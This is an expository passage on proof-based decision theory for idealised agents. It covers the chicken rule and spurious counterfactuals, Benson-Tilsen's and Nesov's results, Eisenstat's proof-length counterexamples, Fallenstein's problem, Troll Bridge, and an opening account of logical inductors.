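The name comes from the standard argument that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it halts. If such a program existed, another program could run it to get a prediction about itself and then do the opposite. An agent can use the same trick against any predictor it can simulate in enough detail. Here the predictor is the agent's own proof search.

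Suppose that the natural proofs of what each action pays are at most L symbols long. These proofs come from the code of U() alone, so a designer can find them and measure them before the agent runs. The agent then needs to be ignorant only while it considers proofs up to that length. It can work as follows:

1. Go through all proofs up to a bound M, which is somewhat larger than 2L. If one of them proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
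2. Otherwise, collect every theorem of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u" that has a proof of at most L symbols, and return the action with the highest u.

The factor of 2 comes from combining two proofs, each at most L symbols long. Suppose the agent could find a spurious proof of "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" within L symbols. The natural proof of "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" also fits within L symbols. Joining the two and adding a few lines to show that U() cannot return both numbers gives a proof of A() ≠ 1. If L is 1,000 and the extra lines take 50 symbols, this proof has at most 2,050 symbols. With M set to 2,050 or more, step 1 would have found the proof and the agent would have acted against it, making its conclusion false. A sound theory cannot prove a false statement, so the spurious proof cannot exist.

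This version requires only that PA be consistent. Step 1 is now a finite search, so if the agent returned an action that PA proves it doesn't return, PA could also prove that it does, by tracing the run. PA would then be inconsistent.

As Nesov notes, the guarantee is the same as with an oracle, except that the designer must know L. PA still proves what the agent does, but no such proof can be much shorter than M. A short proof of A() = 1 would give a proof of A() ≠ 2 in a few more symbols, and the agent would return 2. The rule therefore puts the agent's output after the payoffs in the derivation order. This is the most literal form of the ignorance claim, because the designer can specify the point up to which the agent must be ignorant of its output.

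With a suitable M, the diagonal step also ensures that no spurious proof is shorter than the natural one, however complicated the universe is. The agent has to search longer, though, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

Without the rule, a designer cannot easily tell whether a spurious proof fits within L symbols, because that depends on how much length Löb's theorem adds, which mathematicians do not know. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a k-symbol proof of "if P is provable, then P". According to the paper, a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the Löbian argument "from a possibility theorem into a ...". Nesov's agent does not need such a bound, because L depends only on the universe's code.

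A designer who doesn't know L could make the stopping point depend on what the search finds. For each action, the agent tries longer and longer proofs until one establishes a payoff. If it first finds a proof that it does not take the action, it takes the action immediately. If PA is consistent, any proof that the agent does not take the action must therefore be longer than the proof of the payoff it uses. This prevents the agent from first disproving an action and then deriving an absurd payoff from the disproof. The guarantee is weaker than Nesov's because a spurious payoff could still have some other, very short proof, and the search would stop there before reaching the natural payoff.

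The diagonal step still lets the agent prove some things connected with its action. In a prisoner's dilemma, it must be unable to prove "I cooperate" too early, but it can prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", and it needs conditionals like this to cooperate. Nesov also tries the method on a problem where a weak predictor has to foresee the choice of a much more powerful agent, and the key question is when the agent chooses its policy.

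### The first value the agent tries

Playing chicken is sufficient for choosing well in these simple universes. To find out whether anything less would be enough, Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly what an agent without the rule does. As before, his agent keeps the first payoff that PA proves for each action and compares these payoffs.

Let u be the true payoff of an action and f the first payoff the agent checks for it. The agent's choice depends only on u and f for each action, not on the rest of the search order. PA can prove u from the universe's code. If PA also proves a different payoff for the action, it proves that the agent does not take the action, and therefore proves every payoff for it, including f. The agent then keeps f, because it checks f first. Otherwise it keeps u.

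Let action 1 be taking the $5 and action 2 be taking the $10, with ties going to action 2. Then u₁ = 5 and u₂ = 10, and the agent takes the $5 exactly when f₂ is less than both 5 and f₁.

The condition is enough because the earlier argument from Löb's theorem then applies. If PA proved A() ≠ 2, the agent would keep f₂ as the value of taking the $10 and have either 5 or f₁ as the value of taking the $5. Both are larger than f₂, so it would take the $5.

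The condition is also necessary. Suppose the agent takes the $5. Whatever PA proves about the payoff of that action is then true, so the agent has kept 5 for it. If the agent had kept 10 for the $10, it would have taken the $10, so it must have kept f₂ instead, and f₂ must be less than 5. To see that f₂ must also be less than f₁, suppose it were not. If PA proved A() ≠ 1, the agent would keep f₁ for the $5 and f₂ for the $10, and it would take the $10, even on a tie. PA can verify this, so it would prove that if "A() ≠ 1" is provable, then A() ≠ 1. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove A() ≠ 1, and the agent would not take the $5, which contradicts the assumption that it does.

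| First value tried for the $5 (f₁) | First value tried for the $10 (f₂) | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 3 | 1 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 100 | 7 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

With more than two actions, the same comparison applies to each pair. The lower-paying action wins a pair only if both its true payoff and its first value exceed the first value of the higher-paying action. Benson-Tilsen proves that exactly one action wins against all the others, and that the agent takes it.

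Trying 0 first for both bills works in the table, but only because the tie-break favours the $10. If the bills are swapped, so that action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5, the same search order fails. If PA proves A() ≠ 1, the agent keeps 0 for action 1 and either 5 or 0 for action 2, so it takes action 2 either way. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A() ≠ 1, and the agent takes the $5.

A designer who knows the possible payoffs, but not which action brings which, therefore needs a search order that works for every assignment of payoffs to actions. Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that the only such orders are those in which the first value tried for each action is at least as high as every possible payoff. Any other order fails because of the action whose first value is lowest. In some universes another action pays more than that value, and the agent then doesn't take the low-valued action,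 however much it would have paid.

Trying the highest value first amounts to playing chicken, described in the corollary's title as "the only way to win". If PA proved that the agent does not take an action, the agent would record the highest possible payoff for that action and so have every reason to take it.

He has since replaced this theorem with a more general one that does not assume the agent tries payoffs one by one. It covers any agent that learns about the universe only through the oracle's answers about payoffs, and that halts on every consistent pattern of answers. If such an agent takes the best action in every universe that looks up its payoff in a table, it must play chicken against each action in turn and then take the best one.

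Suppose the agent would do something other than a if it learned that a is provably not its action. This follows from the agent's code, so PA proves that if "A() ≠ a" is provable, then A() ≠ a. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A() ≠ a. This argument doesn't depend on the utility of a, so the agent fails to take a even in a universe where a has very high utility.

This is a very strong argument for the ignorance claim, but it applies only to agents that judge actions by provable conditionals. It also does not cover universes that contain other agents with oracles. In such universes, the agent may be unable to prove the consequences of any action, because it cannot prove what the other agents' oracles will answer.

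### From the best outcome down

An agent can play chicken without having the rule in its code. Soares and Fallenstein describe a best-first procedure that returns the first action that provably leads to the best outcome, and tries the second-best outcome only if there is no such action. The procedure fails when it evaluates a program that always returns "Low", but it does better when it evaluates itself.

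Suppose PA proved that an agent using this procedure does not take a particular action. PA would then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would take it, contradicting the first proof. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that PA never rules out any of the agent's actions.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose the agent choosing between the two bills checks the $10 first. It finds that PA proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" and takes the $10. PA can verify this short run, so it proves A() = 10 and therefore A() ≠ 5. The spurious "if A() = 5, then U() = 10" follows, but it does no harm because the agent never checks the $5.

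Suppose instead that the agent checks the $5 first. If PA proved "if A() = 5, then U() = 10", it would also prove A() ≠ 5. The agent would then take the $5, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, it proves neither statement, so the agent moves on to the $10 and takes it. The agent gets $10 in either order, but PA can prove which action it takes only when it checks the $10 first.

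Fallenstein pointed out the exception in a comment on a similar agent, which *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) defines in provability logic. Fallenstein wrote that the agent either obtains the best possible outcome or finds no spurious conditionals. Another commenter, orthonormal, concluded that only the "malignant" spurious conditionals need to be eliminated. So for an agent that searches from the top, a proof of its output may exist as long as the agent does not use it to undervalue an action.

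The simplest agent in that post is a sentence A that is true exactly when PA proves "if A, then O", where O is the outcome the agent wants. Being true and being false are its two actions. If O is the same as A, PA trivially proves "if A, then A", so A is true and so is O. If O is the negation of A, then "if A, then O" amounts to "not A", so A is true exactly when PA proves "not A". By Löb's theorem, A is then equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". PA is consistent, so A is false and O is again true.

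With more actions and outcomes, the agent collects every provable conditional from an action to an outcome and chooses the action paired with the outcome it ranks highest. Slepnev commented that the chicken rule was "gone now" and that he no longer remembered why they had needed it. Fallenstein replied that the 2011 agent looks for only one utility value for each action. An agent that chooses the action with the highest value needs no separate rule, because any action it provably doesn't take appears to lead to the best outcome. Demski called this an implicit chicken rule.

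Provability logic also makes these agents easier to analyse. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate an agent's code into formulas. The agent's own action can appear in its formulas only inside □, because the agent has to reason about the universe and cannot run it. The action can appear outside □ in the universe's formulas, because the universe runs the agent. An ordinary program can decide whether the resulting formulas are true, so it can in principle work out what the agent does without an oracle.

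*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that the best-first agent does at least as well as any rival decision procedure that provability logic can express, on any problem whose outcome provably depends only on the action. The proof assumes that the agent reasons in a sound theory that can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. According to a comment on the post, Fallenstein checked that the result should also hold for agents with an explicit chicken rule. The agent's theory has to be strong enough for the problem. If a universe rewards one action when PA is consistent and another when it is not, an agent that reasons in PA cannot find out which action is better.

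### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen's own corollary supports the rule, but he objects that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". The agent gives up only theorems about which action it takes, and keeps those about what each action leads to. In Nesov's finite version, it gives up the theorems about its own action only temporarily. Benson-Tilsen suggests that logically omniscient agents may be unable to avoid handicapping themselves in this way. He takes this as a reason to develop theories of logical uncertainty, which drop the assumption of omniscience.

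It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep the rule. The agent never acts on the rule if its theory is sound, so the rule can look like dead code. But S cannot prove that the agent never acts on it, because that would again amount to S proving its own consistency. An agent that changes its code only when S proves the change harmless would therefore have no proof that deleting the rule is harmless. Agents with other standards might still delete it, and Benson-Tilsen leaves the question open.

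The chicken rule is harder to apply when the agent has a probability distribution over possible theories of the world and evaluates an action by conditioning on the statement that it takes it. The obvious counterpart of the rule is to immediately take any action that has probability 0. Demski sees a reason to keep this rule, since it makes the conditional probabilities well defined. But in the framework that Benson-Tilsen considers, which Paul Christiano and colleagues developed, the rule may guarantee each action only an infinitesimal probability, which is above 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. For learning agents, the counterpart of the rule is the exploration that Demski and Garrabrant describe.

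*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection, that the agent can go wrong through facts that merely correlate with its choice. Its example is an agent that pictures the number of the bill it is about to take, and pictures a number at no other time. From scans of its brain, one might prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will take the $5. Taking the $10 would mean picturing a 10, which contradicts that proof, and a contradiction implies any payoff for the $10. The post makes the same argument with a perfect predictor in place of the mental image.

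This does not seem to work against either version of the rule. If S proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that taking the $10 involves picturing a 10, then S also proves that the agent does not take the $10. The oracle reports that theorem however long or indirect its proof is, so the chicken rule applies. In the finite version, any proof of a spurious payoff that is short enough for the agent to use would lead to a proof within M that the agent does not take the action, whether or not the first proof mentions mental images.

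The post is more convincing when it calls the rule "a hack" that avoids one contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals. The rule helps an agent only when it reasons about itself, so the agent can't use it to work out what would have happened if the program that always returns "Low" had returned "High". A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested a more general method. The agent would suppose that it takes an action, then add its other beliefs in order of priority, dropping any that contradict what it has already accepted. Slepnev liked the idea but thought the hard part was describing the universe apart from the agent, since nobody knew how to find all the parts of one program that depend on another.

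Nesov at first thought that the chicken rule might solve this problem too. Because S never rules out an action, adding "A() = a" to S gives a consistent theory of what follows from any action a, even one the agent never takes. He then noticed that replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse would give the same result. That requires finding every copy of the agent in the universe, which was the original difficulty. The chicken rule avoids this search because the agent makes itself opaque to S wherever it occurs. But a consistent theory of an untaken action can still be wrong, and Fallenstein later constructed a problem in which the agent takes the worse action for this reason.

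## Agents that do not know their action and still choose badly

The chicken rule worked on the two bills and on Newcomb's problem because PA could prove the correct payoff of every action from the code of the universe. If PA had also proved a wrong payoff for an action, it could have proved that the agent doesn't take that action, and the rule excludes such proofs.

This protection disappears when the correct payoff has no proof. PA can then prove a wrong payoff for an action without ruling the action out. An agent that cannot know its own output may therefore still take the worse option.

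### A shorter proof as the mark of a real consequence

At a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Garrabrant conjectured that proof length separates real consequences from spurious ones. For two sentences φ and ψ, if the shortest proof of "if φ, then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ, then not ψ", then according to the conjecture ψ would really follow from φ.

This gives the right answer about the two bills if the agent plays chicken. A proof that taking the $5 pays $5 is short because it uses only a few lines of the universe's code. A proof that it pays anything else has to show that the agent doesn't take the $5, and the chicken rule makes any such proof long.

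Garrabrant kept the conjecture informal on purpose. He did not define "much shorter" or fix a proof system, and he relied on people's intuitions about what a real consequence is. In Newcomb's problem, for example, "the second box is empty" is a real consequence of taking both boxes, even for someone who takes only one. At first, most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false. After repeatedly failing to find a counterexample, they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture".

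### Ten if arithmetic is consistent

The MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat then found one, which he sets out in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It consists of a universe and an agent:

- U() returns 5 if A() = 2. If A() = 1, it returns 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if PA is inconsistent.
- A() returns 1 if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10". Otherwise it returns 2.

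The agent doesn't need to look into action 2, which obviously pays 5. PA proves that action 1 pays 0, even though one would expect it to pay 10 because PA is consistent. The proof inside PA starts by assuming that the agent takes action 1 and U() is not 0.

1. If PA were inconsistent, action 1 would pay 0. So PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its proof search succeeds. So PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".
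3. PA can verify that this proof exists, and that the agent returns 1 when it does. So PA proves A() = 1.
4. If PA also proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 0", it would prove both U() = 10 and U() = 0 and would be inconsistent. By line 1 it is consistent, so it does not prove this.
5. PA therefore does not refute the supposition "A() = 1 and U() is not 0". In other words, PA with this supposition as an extra axiom is a consistent theory.

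The theory made up of PA and the supposition now proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent, so the supposition contradicts PA. PA therefore proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 0.

PA does not prove the opposite conditional, "if A() = 1, then U() is not 0". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA can prove that if it is inconsistent, the agent's search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. If PA could also prove that action 1 does not yield 0, it would prove its own consistency.

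The conjecture gives the wrong answer however one defines "much shorter", because one conditional has a proof and its opposite has none. The conjecture implies that the agent would get nothing if it took action 1, and even that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

The agent never finds the proof it is looking for, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. It is also ignorant of its output in the demanding sense, because PA has no proof, of any length, of what the agent returns. PA cannot prove A() = 1, because that is false. It cannot prove A() = 2 either. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would return 1, so a proof of A() = 2 would again be a proof of PA's consistency. The agent in Eisenstat's original version had an explicit chicken rule and made the same choice.

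Eisenstat locates the error in line 2, which reasons from the action to the proof search that produced it. The inference is logically valid but "causally backwards". Someone who imagines pulling a fire alarm to test it does not conclude that the building is on fire, even though fire is the usual reason for pulling one. Causal models prevent this backward inference by cutting the arrows that lead into the imagined action, so that imagining it changes only its effects. Eisenstat notes that nobody has a good counterpart of this operation for logical facts.

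One defence of PA's answer is that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in PA might treat consistency as something its choice could affect. Eisenstat considered this defence and found it unsatisfying. If the agent lacks the information, it should reach no conclusion about the utility of action 1, but it reaches a definite and wrong one. This seems to be a decisive reason not to treat PA's conditional as a forecast.

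### Limited searches and extra axioms

The counterexample still works if the agent checks only proofs of up to n symbols. The agent returns 2 after a finite search, and PA can prove this by tracing the run. Since A() = 1 is provably false, PA also proves the conditional that seemed right, "if A() = 1, then U() = 10". But any such proof must be longer than n symbols, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

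The proof that action 1 yields 0 is still short. Eisenstat gives its length as O(log n), so raising n from a million to a trillion roughly doubles the part that depends on n. Both conditionals now have proofs, but the wrong one's proof is much shorter. This agent's ignorance is of the mild kind, because a proof of its output exists but the agent cannot reach it in time.

In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, LaVictoire describes an attempt to rescue the conjecture, which came out of conversations with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. They add to the axioms the background facts that should stay fixed, such as the consistency of PA, along with the action under consideration. These axioms may contradict each other, in which case they prove everything, but some conclusions still have much shorter proofs than others. If d(φ) is the length of the shortest proof of φ from the axioms,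 the score of φ is

ν(φ) = d(not φ) / (d(not φ) + d(φ)).

If the shortest proof of φ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of its negation has 9,900, for example, φ scores 0.99.

In Eisenstat's example, the axioms are PA, "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1". The conclusion U() = 10 follows in a few lines from the code of U(). Reaching U() = 0 requires first proving something like Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so U() = 10 scores close to 1, which is the intuitive answer. A commenter points out that this depends on what the reasoner already knows. The contradiction is much easier to reach for a reasoner who already knows the incompleteness theorem, as a human logician does.

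LaVictoire conjectured that the correct consequences are those that score highly once one adds enough axioms about consistency. Eisenstat found a counterexample to a stronger version, which adds the axiom that PA is sound. LaVictoire updated the post to say that the revised conjecture fails too.

The counterexample uses an arithmetical sentence X with no short proof or disproof, such as a claim about the result of a very long computation. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, while action b yields 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof that a yields 10. No such proof exists, so it takes b.

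If we add the axiom that the agent takes a, then the agent must have found a short proof that a pays 10, and since PA is sound, a does pay 10. This argument takes only a few lines and doesn't use X, so it gives the same answer when X is false and a would really have paid nothing. Here backward reasoning makes the estimate too optimistic, whereas in the original example it made the agent too pessimistic about the action it didn't take.

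In a discussion under *A New Proposal for Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat remarks that this counterexample wasn't deep, since statements that are hard to evaluate are easy to generate. He also describes an affinity between "easy" facts, facts that depend on little while much depends on them, and "early" facts, and calls the revised conjecture an attempt to formalise it. Proof length was therefore a candidate for a formal definition of logical time, and the counterexamples are evidence against it. In later work, *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction, which requires replacing probability with a more general notion.

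### A reward for an action that PA has not ruled out

In Fallenstein's problem, the payoff depends directly on what PA can prove about the agent. Here a₁ and a₂ mean "the agent takes action 1" and "the agent takes action 2", and □ means "PA proves".

| Outcome | Condition | Example payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | a₁ and not □¬a₁ | $10 |
| 2 | a₂ | $5 |
| 3 (worst) | a₁ and □¬a₁ | $0 |

Action 1 therefore pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it. A program that returns action 1 without deliberating gets the $10, because PA cannot prove that the program does something else.

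The best-first agent does worse. It looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome before it tries the next best outcome. Let C be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not". PA proves C as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves C. Taking action 1 when PA has proved otherwise brings outcome 3, so PA also proves "if action 1, then outcome 3".
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA can easily prove "if action 2, then outcome 2", and the agent would take action 2 on reaching that proof. It must have stopped earlier, so PA proves that action 1 leads to outcome 1 or proves that it leads to outcome 2.
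3. Only one outcome can occur. The proof from line 2 and the proof from line 1 therefore combine into a proof that the agent does not take action 1.
4. So if PA proves C, then C is true. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, and by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

It follows that PA proves that action 1 brings the worst outcome. The agent takes action 2 and gets $5.

PA still contains no proof of what the agent does because, as before, a proof that it doesn't take action 1 would make it take action 1. The agent is certain that action 1 would be a disaster but cannot prove that it will avoid that action.

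This result also shows that Fallenstein's earlier test for spurious conditionals can fail. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent refrains from the action. When every action leads to some outcome, the situation is "fully informative", and the best-first agent provably takes the action with the best outcome. Fallenstein's problem is fully informative, but the test counts taking $5 over $10 as optimal because it is wrong about action 1 in the same way as the agent.

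Fallenstein explains the mistake using models of PA, the structures in which all of its axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Others, called nonstandard models, also contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In some of these, an extra number fits PA's definition of a proof that the agent does not take action 1, although no real proof exists.

An agent that asks what follows from action 1 in effect considers every model in which it takes action 1. In the standard model it takes action 2, so only nonstandard models are left, and in all of those it takes action 1 because it "provably" does not. The chicken rule, or the best-first search that does the same job, guarantees that at least one such model exists, so the supposition is consistent. But in every such model the agent is acting against a proof, which this problem penalises.

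In Fallenstein's problem, it seems that the agent could have had the $10 just by taking action 1. Fallenstein contrasts this with an "evil" problem, which punishes an agent for doing whatever one particular program does. Every agent fails the evil problem built around its own program, and acting differently would not have helped, because the problem would then have punished that action instead. One might still object that Fallenstein's problem is unfair because it rewards something other than the action. The optimality theorem for the best-first agent probably doesn't cover it, since the theorem requires the outcome to depend provably only on the action.

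The proof applies to an agent that reasons in PA. For an agent with a stronger theory, one would have to rewrite the problem so that the payoff depends on what the stronger theory proves.

### The troll under the bridge

Demski retells Eisenstat's example as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to get across a river. It can wade through the stream, which is unpleasant, or use a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", and in the simplest version this means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

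- 10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent;
- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent;
- 0 if the agent does not cross.

The agent looks for every provable conditional from an action to a payoff and takes the action with the highest payoff. By default, it stays off the bridge. This design handles the five-and-ten problem. Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". The following argument takes place in PA.

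1. Suppose PA proves L.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent can prove that staying off the bridge pays 0. It therefore crosses only if PA has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
4. By line 1, PA has also proved that crossing pays −10. Crossing cannot have two payoffs, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA then also proves that crossing pays 10, as a conditional with a false antecedent. The agent crosses when it finds such a proof, and PA can verify this, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
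6. By lines 4 and 5, PA is inconsistent.
7. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
8. So if PA proves L, then crossing does imply U = −10, which is L itself. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

The agent compares −10 with 0 and wades. Demski's post applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which a commenter points out is not valid in general. The proof given here discharges that assumption by line 8, so the objection does not arise. Another commenter worked out the step from line 4 to the inconsistency of PA, which the post leaves out.

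As in the earlier examples, the agent cannot prove that it will stay off the bridge. Such a proof would make crossing appear to yield 10, and the agent would cross.

A reader named Stuart objects that the argument depends heavily on a detail of the agent's code. If the agent crossed by default whenever it found no useful proof, crossing would no longer imply that PA had proved anything. Demski replies that the troll can be changed to also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The troll can fairly be tailored to each agent because the example is meant to test a particular decision theory, and Demski's standard for a "dumb reason" is that the theory's own supporters should agree it is one.

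### Is it a mistake not to cross?

Demski does not object to the decision itself in this version, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs in PA can never establish that. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode looks wrong, since the agent ought to be unsure. It also reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing the bridge.

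One commenter thought the reasoning was sane when rephrased: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski answered with a chess example. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves, but then reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. The player has used the move as evidence about their own skill before working out what the move achieves.

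When the commenter pressed the point, Demski conceded that a player whose skill varies from day to day can reasonably expect more mistakes after a move that looks foolish on other grounds. Demski still rejects the circular case, in which the move looks foolish only because the player expects mistakes to follow from it. It is less clear whether the agent's proof is circular in this way, because an agent that needs proof has an independent reason to stay off the bridge.

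Another commenter drew what seems the most useful distinction, between observing the agent and deciding as the agent. The agent's conditional is right for an outside observer who knows its code. On seeing the agent step onto the bridge, that observer should conclude that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding whether to step onto the bridge, so it should consider only what crossing would cause.

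Demski says the crux is whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think that it controls whether PA is consistent. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory readily accept that it does and regard the problem as unfair. On their view, crossing would make PA inconsistent, so the agent is sensible not to cross.

The problem resembles an old objection to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what an agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory appears to recommend not smoking, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. Similarly, the agent facing the troll stays off the bridge because crossing is a sign of inconsistency. According to Demski, both evidential decision theory and the theory this agent follows add the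 action to what the agent knows, as if it were an observation, and see what follows.

### An agent that can take a risk

Demski's stronger case against the agent uses a version with probabilities. This agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. If P(cross) = 0, it crosses, which is a probabilistic form of the chicken rule, and if P(not cross) = 0, it stays off. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays off in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0.

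Suppose L is provable and the agent crosses. The expected payoff of crossing is then −10 wherever it is defined, which is worse than 0, so the expected payoff cannot be why the agent crossed. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if L is provable, L is true, and by Löb's theorem L is provable.

The size of the penalty makes no difference. Suppose the explosion has a payoff of -0.000001 instead of -10, and the agent would otherwise put the chance of an explosion at 1%. The expected payoff of crossing would then be about 9.9, so the agent should cross. But it has a proof that crossing leads to the explosion, so it gives the explosion probability 1 and turns down almost 10 to avoid losing a millionth. The agent was built to weigh risks, so a need for certainty can't excuse its choice. It also satisfies the no-certainty version of the ignorance claim,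 since it gives both actions a probability above 0.

This agent is still logically omniscient, and several readers doubted that the argument would apply to a more realistic one. One suggested that an agent with a rough sense that crossing is 99% likely to pay 10 would cross without needing a proof. Demski answered that even an agent with uncertain logical beliefs becomes certain of L once it sees the proof of L, and its rough estimate no longer matters.

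A later commenter found a more precise gap in the argument, which assumes that the agent values crossing at −10 if L is provable. A limited agent may not have found the proof, and then it might cross for a good reason. If "provable" instead means "within reach of the agent's search", the ordinary form of Löb's theorem no longer applies, because the agent can reach only finitely many theorems. Demski replied that Critch's bounded form of the theorem should fill the gap under some extra assumptions, and agreed that a limited search is not guaranteed to find the right proof.

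The argument therefore seems to affect an agent only once it finds the proof. Demski reports, without giving the derivation, that an agent based on logical induction can cross the bridge many times, collect 10 each time and appear to have learned that crossing is safe, until it finds the proof and never crosses again.

An agent that does not reason logically can avoid the Troll Bridge problem altogether. A reinforcement learner estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received. A troll that punishes exploratory crossings can stop some of these learners from ever using the bridge, but a learner that starts out optimistic crosses for a good reason from the beginning and keeps being rewarded. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski's test for a genuine Troll Bridge problem is that the agent must refuse to cross whatever it believed at the start, and there must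 remain a strong sense that it could cross safely.

Changing the agent's logic might also block the argument. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referring sentences combined with three principles about belief: an agent believes what follows from its beliefs by a single "if–then" step, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and believes every theorem of its logic. The paper shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when self-referring sentences are added, and it proposes two logics that avoid Löb's theorem. The troll argument uses such principles at nearly every step, so it does not automatically carry over to an agent with either of the proposed logics.

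### What supposing an action reveals

The agents in these problems know their own code, so they can tell which reasoning leads to which action. When such an agent supposes that it takes an action, it can therefore infer the reasoning behind it. In Eisenstat's example, taking action 1 means that the proof search succeeded. In Fallenstein's, it means that PA proved the agent would do something else. Crossing the troll's bridge means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. Each problem then assigns a bad payoff if what the agent inferred is true.

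An agent can make this inference without knowing its output, because it only has to suppose that it takes the action. It may therefore still choose badly even if it has no proof of its output, or assigns every action a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The misleading conditionals are still spurious in the sense used for the five-and-ten problem, since they are true only because the agent does not take the action. Unlike in that problem, PA proves them without proving that the action is not taken.

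It is still unsafe for an agent to know its output. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma in which an agent that goes along with a proof about its own action is vulnerable to spurious proofs, while one willing to defy the proof is vulnerable to the troll. Demski calls this a "catch-22" and warns against simply dropping the chicken rule, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls.

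One response is to make the agent trust its own proofs a little less, so that even a proof of disaster leaves it slightly unsure. This can block the argument, but Demski finds it unprincipled. Taking proofs more seriously is better by every ordinary standard of good reasoning, so an agent that improved itself by those standards would start refusing to cross.

Eisenstat presented the bridge as an argument for letting agents estimate the effects of an action separately from what the action implies. Suppose an agent's separate estimate for crossing is 10. Even supposing that L is provable, the agent crosses because it expects 10. That is not a dumb reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. L therefore does not follow from its own provability, and Löb's theorem gives no proof of it. The two kinds of estimate disagree only under the false supposition that L is provable.

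Demski wants an agent's estimates of an action's effects to match its conditional expectations except under the troll's supposition, because an agent whose estimates don't match will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Eisenstat came to accept this argument too. But Demski had not constructed a rule that makes the two agree in practice while allowing that exception. A commenter objected that it isn't reasonable to give an agent a fixed belief that crossing yields 10, and that the agent should be able to correct such estimates when they turn out to be wrong.

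An agent still needs to make some inferences from its action to facts that do not come after it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent does well because supposing that it takes one box also settles what the predictor's earlier run of the same code returned. In the discussion of *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, a commenter concludes that an agent has to reason backward "a short way into math facts" to recognise differently written programs that depend on the same mathematics, but nobody there could say how far back it should reason.

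## Agents that learn to predict themselves

Most decision makers cannot prove what an action will lead to, so they estimate it from experience. A program that does this can estimate its own next action in the same way. It need not be certain what it will do, so it may never have to divide by zero. But it can still keep taking the $5, because it never gathers experience of taking the $10.

### A market in logical sentences

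MIRI researchers introduced logical inductors in 2016 to assign probabilities to logical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor is like a market that opens once a day. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the probability the inductor gives the sentence that day. A theorem prover publishes more theorems each day, and these determine which shares pay out.

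A trader is a program that works out its orders from the prices, with a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is defined as a market that no trader exploits. The standard construction gives each trader a limited budget, adds up all their orders, and searches for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The search goes through the rational numbers by brute force, so the procedure is computable but far too slow to use in practice.

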